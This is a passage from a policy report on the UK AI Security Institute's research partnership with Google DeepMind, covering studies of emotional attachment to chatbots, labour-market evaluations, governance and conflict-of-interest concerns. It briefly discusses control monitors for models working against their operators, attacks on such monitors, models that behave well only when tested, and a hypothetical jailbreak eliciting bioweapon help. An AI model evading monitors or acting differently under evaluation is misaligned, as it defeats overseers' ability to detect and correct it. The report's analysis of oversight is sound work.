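It is hard to decide when a changed preference is a harm, because people also change under the influence of friends and teachers, usually without anyone objecting. Kirk and colleagues approached this question through basic psychological needs, such as autonomy and bonds with other people. This gives researchers something to measure, but someone must still judge how far a company should override what its users ask for.

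The institute's own trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), is a good example of a study in this area. The researchers recruited 3,534 people in the UK. Of these, 2,028 talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 talked to it once. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, at five strengths.

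In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But people who used the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. The researchers compared these results to a pattern found in addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less.

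The effects were modest, and the trial lasted only a month, while people may use a chatbot for much longer. The trial used Llama, a Meta model whose weights are public, because the method requires changing a model's inner workings. No Google DeepMind researcher was an author. A joint study could apply the same method to Gemini, or compare the trial with how people use Gemini in everyday life, though that comparison would need an agreement on personal data.

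### Predicting the effects on work

For the third area, Google DeepMind described a design in which researchers simulate real work tasks, experts score and validate them, and the researchers then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how representative they are. The results should help predict long-term effects on the labour market.

A task might be to answer a customer's complaint or to plan a week's shifts for a hospital ward. People who do the job would judge whether the task is realistic and whether the AI's work is good enough to use. A job may change soon if models do well on the simple tasks that take up most of it, but the effect should be smaller if they succeed only on tasks that rarely come up.

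*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study from outside the partnership, shows how this can work on a large scale. It covers more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and workers experienced in the tasks judged the AI's output. The study found that AI improves at most tasks together rather than suddenly mastering a narrow group of them. This suggests that few kinds of text-based work will be fully protected. Broad improvement could also give workers and governments more warning than sudden jumps would.

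AISI's *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study from February 2026, measured how much AI helps people instead of how well AI works alone. AISI recruited 500 people, gave each person one of four simulated tasks, and let about half use a language model. Those with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute, although the average time they took did not differ significantly.

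Results varied widely by task. AI improved the quality of work by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task, but had no significant effect on a planning task. On a task that involved explaining information to others, it cut the time by 42% without improving quality. The institute treated the figures as preliminary because so few people did each task. It planned to test AI agents on the same tasks with little human help, which would be closer to Google DeepMind's design.

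Neither method shows directly what will happen to jobs. Cost, law or habit may keep employers from using a model for a task it can do. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), a research plan for a new public body, likewise says that estimates of which tasks AI can do are useful, but that a fuller picture needs evidence of how firms actually use AI. Google has a lot of such evidence, which is probably the most useful thing it could bring to joint research on the economy.

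### What the partnership has produced

Ministers have disclosed little about progress. Their answers in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) and in Westminster Brief in February 2026 mostly restated the MoU's aims. On 25 February the minister Baroness Lloyd said implementation was under way but "still in its early phases for many commitments", according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

The clearest evidence of joint work comes from Google DeepMind's main technical safety team. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had worked with the institute to study "some of the practical challenges of control monitoring". Control means safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its operators, and a control monitor watches for signs of this. This work is close to the first research area, since a control monitor may read the model's chain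 of thought as well as its actions.

Shah and Farquhar did not describe the design or results in their summary, or say when the work began, which may have been before the research MoU. They also said their team's work, including the 2025 paper with the institute and others, had helped persuade the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. This is the team's own impression, and the paper came out five months before the partnership.

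There is less on record from the institute. AISI published more than 40 blog posts between the announcement and late October 2026, and none mentions Google DeepMind in its title or summary. Several name other developers, including posts on evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models and on new partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs, a voice AI company. A July 2026 post covers attacks on the internal monitors of "frontier AI companies", which could include Google DeepMind, but the summary does not name the companies. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May, covers the future of monitoring and draws on 25 interviews with experts, but AISI presented it as its own report.

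No joint paper on social and emotional effects or on the economy is publicly known, and neither side has published a shared dataset or the number of staff involved. Some joint work may be unfinished or confidential, and a year is not long for a new research project. Information exchange and technical discussions would also leave no public record.

The economic research may have moved to the AI Economics Institute, which the government set up in June 2026 and which the Treasury and DSIT run jointly. The new institute took over the Future of Work Unit, for which the AI Security Institute had carried out its pilot study. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share insights about how people use AI, and the government promised a working group with them by the end of the month. Google takes part on the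 same terms as its competitors, and the announcement does not mention Google's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute.

Google has also published its own economic research. In July 2026, PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs* reported on a study of nearly 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search over two weeks in April. People used AI for work in about two-thirds of occupations, but for only about a fifth of the tasks within a typical occupation. All 17 authors were from Google and Google DeepMind.

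## Whether the institute can judge a company it works with

The AI Security Institute tests Google DeepMind's Gemini models for dangers and also does research with the company. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding about a Gemini model. But it has not published detailed results for any named Gemini model, so outsiders have almost nothing to check.

### The question Fortune asked

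When Fortune reported the research partnership on 10 December 2025, it noted that the institute would still be testing the models of a company that was now its partner. Kahn asked Google DeepMind's William Isaac how this might affect the institute's objectivity. By Kahn's account, Isaac did not answer directly. He said the research agreement created "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction", and cited its focus on future questions, the absence of payment and the plan to publish results.

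The lack of payment matters because a tester that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Publication lets other researchers check the joint papers. But Fortune had asked about the tests, and Isaac was describing the research. A published paper on AI and employment does not show how the institute graded Gemini's safeguards.

Isaac also did not explain what keeps the two relationships apart, including whether the institute uses different people for testing and for joint research. The separation looks thin on Google's side, because Isaac helped to announce both the research partnership and, in August 2026, Google's new method for outside testing. Most of the answer would have to come from the institute, because it decides who runs its tests and who approves the results.

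### Dependence on goodwill

The institute can test a closed model only if the developer agrees, so it has a reason to avoid conflict. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME in January 2025, adding that this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". Officials had dropped their request for model weights because of the same concern.

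A tester in this position can be biased without falsifying anything. It might skip a test that the company dislikes, or call a weakness "moderate" when "serious" would be just as accurate.

However, the companies also gain from the arrangement. Google mentioned the institute's early access in its launch post for Gemini 3 Pro, presumably because outside testing makes a model look safer. Companies have not always withdrawn access after public criticism. Anthropic gave the institute its Mythos model in April 2026, despite the institute's 2024 findings that Claude's safeguards were weak. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

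This is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about Google, which has not had to respond to detailed public criticism from the institute. The Star reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Gemini, so its testers have been willing to find fault with Google's models. But the article does not give the version of Gemini or the date of the test, so the test may have come before the research partnership.

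Google could also reduce the institute's access without much embarrassment. It gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and the public did not find out for five months.

The institute depends on goodwill in its dealings with every developer. This dependence began in 2023 and would continue even if its research partnership with Google DeepMind ended.

### Dependence on Google's models and data

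The research partnership makes the institute more dependent on Google DeepMind. The work on models' reasoning requires checkpoints and training records that the company can refuse to supply. The institute could therefore lose a research project, as well as early access to the next model, over a harsh test result.

Joint work also creates what auditors call a self-review problem, in which people assess something they helped to make. Google DeepMind's safety team has worked with the institute on control monitors, for example. If Google later argued that a powerful Gemini model was safe to release because such a monitor would catch any sabotage, the institute's testers would be judging a method their colleagues had helped to develop. They might overlook the same weaknesses their colleagues had, even if they had no wish to please Google.

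The institute can also do research without Google. Its trial on emotional attachment used Llama, whose weights are public, and it has partnerships with other companies. But these cannot replace Google's own records of how it trained Gemini. Open publication is only a partial safeguard, because outside researchers can criticise the studies the institute publishes but will never see those it decided not to propose.

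The institute could reduce these risks by keeping the people who test Gemini apart from those who do research with Google, and by asking outsiders to review the tests. It is not publicly known whether the institute does either.

This is the concern about bias most closely related to the December 2025 agreements. The institute's research partnerships with other developers also raise it.

### What else the government wants from Google

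The institute is part of a government that has other interests in Google. Kahn noted that Google committed £5 billion to the UK in 2025 for AI infrastructure and research and to help modernise government computer systems. Officials are trying out Extract, a tool based on Gemini that turns an old planning document into digital data in 40 seconds instead of two hours. The government says a Gemini pilot in Northern Ireland saved teachers an average of 10 hours a week. Ministers who promote such tools would not welcome a public finding that Gemini was unsafe.

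TIME argued more broadly in January 2025 that the government had reason not to antagonise the heads of AI companies, because they could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hoped would help a struggling economy.

Google DeepMind is especially important to the UK. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group, cited an estimate that the UK's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers would fall from 7.2% to 1.9% without DeepMind. AI Now described the company as a "national champion" with a foreign owner. Ian Hogarth, now chair of the AI Security Institute, asked in a 2018 essay whether the government should have blocked Google's takeover and whether it could still buy DeepMind back.

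The MoU's clause on conflicts of interest concerns government purchasing. Under the UK government's text, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates when they compete for contracts. Neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future purchases. Such a conflict could arise if, for example, Google engineers on loan to a department helped write the requirements for a contract that Google then bid for.

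The clause is useful to Google's competitors and to taxpayers. It does not cover the institute's tests, and, like the rest of the MoU, it is not binding.

The government could answer that a customer has good reason to want honest tests. If schools use Gemini, a hidden fault could do ministers more harm later than a bad report would now. This argument is convincing for faults the public would notice, such as a chatbot giving pupils dangerous advice, but less so for a weakness that only a skilled attacker would use, since ministers might never have to answer for it.

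The institute's move to the Cabinet Office may distance it somewhat from these commercial interests. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

The government has also signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which could create similar pressure when the institute tests their models.

### Staff who move between government and industry

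Irving led an AI safety team at Google DeepMind before he joined the institute in early 2024, according to Hogarth. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor who became a research director at the same time, had started working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Pawan Mudigonda, another research director, also used to work at Google DeepMind.

No prominent move from the institute to Google DeepMind is publicly known. Irving has left the institute, but the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

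The closest recent parallel involves Anthropic and ARIA, a public body that invests public money in research. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA. In a House of Commons letter of September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious to manage by having the person stand aside from certain decisions.

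A tester who used to work at Google DeepMind may trust old colleagues too readily or still own Google shares, and any tester may hope for a job there. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, but The Star reports that many of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some of them call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

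The institute would find it difficult to avoid hiring from the companies, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. Former insiders may also know better which faults a developer is likely to overlook. Irving was not obviously deferential to his former industry, since he did not rule out a second request for model weights.

Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. He called the decision "expensive". The company's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion. It is not publicly known whether staff who came from Google DeepMind must sell their Google shares or stay away from tests of Gemini.

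Staff moves are a concern whenever the institute tests a leading developer. The research partnership may add slightly to this concern, because testers could meet future employers on projects staffed by both sides.

### A weakness found a week before launch

These pressures would be strongest if a test produced bad news for Google shortly before a launch. The case below is invented but follows what is known of the arrangements.

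*Example: a way round the safeguards of a new Gemini model*

Google gives the institute a new Gemini model three weeks before launch. Two weeks later, the testers find a prompt that makes the model help with almost any request about biological weapons.

The testers tell Google what they find. If the terms that TIME reported still apply, Google has kept no logs of the tests, so its engineers know only what the institute explains to them. The institute also tells its own managers, and perhaps ministers and the national security agencies, but not Parliament, the public or Google's customers.

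Google now has a week to decide whether to postpone the launch, add a filter that blocks the prompt, or launch on time and fix the problem later. The institute cannot order a delay, but it may have time to retest the model if Google sends a fix quickly.

Google publishes a model card when it launches the model. The card may describe the weakness, mention it vaguely as a finding by an outside tester, or leave it out. The institute keeps the prompt secret so that nobody can copy the attack. Months later, it may include the result in a report on general trends without naming the model.

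Whether the institute could publish more than this depends on its testing agreement with Google, which is not public. According to The Star, the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

If Google launched the model without a fix, the institute could ask ministers to press the company or warn public bodies that use Gemini. It could also object publicly, at the risk of losing access to the next model. Ministers could also tell departments to stop using Gemini.

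The institute's closeness to the company would probably most affect how the testers graded the weakness. If biologists disagreed about whether the model's instructions would work, the testers would have to decide how strongly to word their warning, and nobody outside would know how they had decided.

A good relationship could also help, since researchers who already work with Google may know which engineers can fix a fault in time. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said.

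Parliament could examine how the institute handles such cases, but it has sometimes struggled to get the institute's attention. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. On 13 October the committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about how they work with the institute and then heard from the institute itself, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

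### The complaint that the institute has too little access

Many critics think the institute is too far from the companies rather than too close. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The Star reported that two years later the institute's researchers still did not receive information about how companies train and build their leading models.

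The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that the voluntary system also affects the quality of tests. According to Computer Weekly's summary of its case, developers can make a model look good by training it on the test questions or by choosing which tests to use, and a small change to a model after a test can override its safety features. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing served companies better than regulators or the public. Companies have commercial reasons to prioritise performance and safety problems that could damage their reputation, and these may not be the problems that matter most to society.

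The Ada Lovelace Institute also pointed out that the government's testers could not attach conditions to a release, such as further tests or specific safeguards. It concluded that testing needs a law under which the state approves models before they go on the market.

The government's institute wrote in a blog post that it was "acutely aware" that models may perform differently in real use, and that it was studying their direct effects on users. This answers part of the technical criticism but not the legal criticism, because only Parliament can give the institute powers.

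These criticisms came before the research partnership and apply to voluntary testing of any company's models. The AI Now Institute similarly warned in 2024 that the government's institute risked becoming a provider of voluntary services to large companies. That warning has become more relevant to Google DeepMind since December 2025, because under the partnership the government's institute helps with the company's research as well as testing its models.

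The complaints about closeness and about poor access both arise because the company controls access. The institute has to stay on good terms with the company and may still receive less access than it needs.

Joint research could improve the tests. For example, the institute studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass, and testers might not detect this from its answers alone. They would have a better chance if they could read the model's reasoning and knew from the developer how training has affected it. The planned joint work on monitoring could provide this knowledge.

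But this benefit is hard to reconcile with Isaac's answer to Fortune. Research with Google can improve the tests of Gemini only if the testers learn from it, so a strict separation between research and testing would protect the institute's objectivity but lose some of this benefit. A sensible compromise would share technical knowledge with the testers but keep anyone who works with Google out of decisions about grading and publication. It is not publicly known whether the institute has such a rule.

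### Proposals for legal powers

A legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult on it shortly, according to SCL. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government had not kept the promise by July.

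The minister Baroness Lloyd was asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and she again pointed to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament. On 10 December, the day Fortune reported the partnership, an MP complained that there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session. The MP called for a "strengthened statutory remit" for the institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

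Supporters of reform disagree about whether the institute should become a regulator:

- ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it an independent regulator that licenses developers of the most powerful models.
- The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and argues that it should not regulate.
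- Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development on the basis of broad principles.
- Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The choice affects how much harm a conflict of interest could do. If the institute became a regulator and kept its research partnerships, it would make binding decisions about its partners, and they might share less information with it. A separate regulator could leave the institute free to work closely with developers, but any bias in the institute's findings could affect the regulator's decisions. Moving the institute further from ministers would mainly address the government's commercial interest in Google. Under any of these plans, the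 institute would probably still need Google's cooperation for joint research.

Narayan (2026) wrote to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it in that form, the government could test Gemini even though Google is an American company.

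Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended ways to close the gaps it had found in the UK's framework, and argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable.

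The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 30 November. In the exchange, which Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham read from a letter the institute had just sent him. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham said he would publish the letter and called for "a new conversation about AI".

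The institute was willing to warn the Prime Minister about the industry as a whole, but the passage on AI development did not single out a company. In early December 2026 the institute still had no legal right to test a Gemini model that Google did not want to share.
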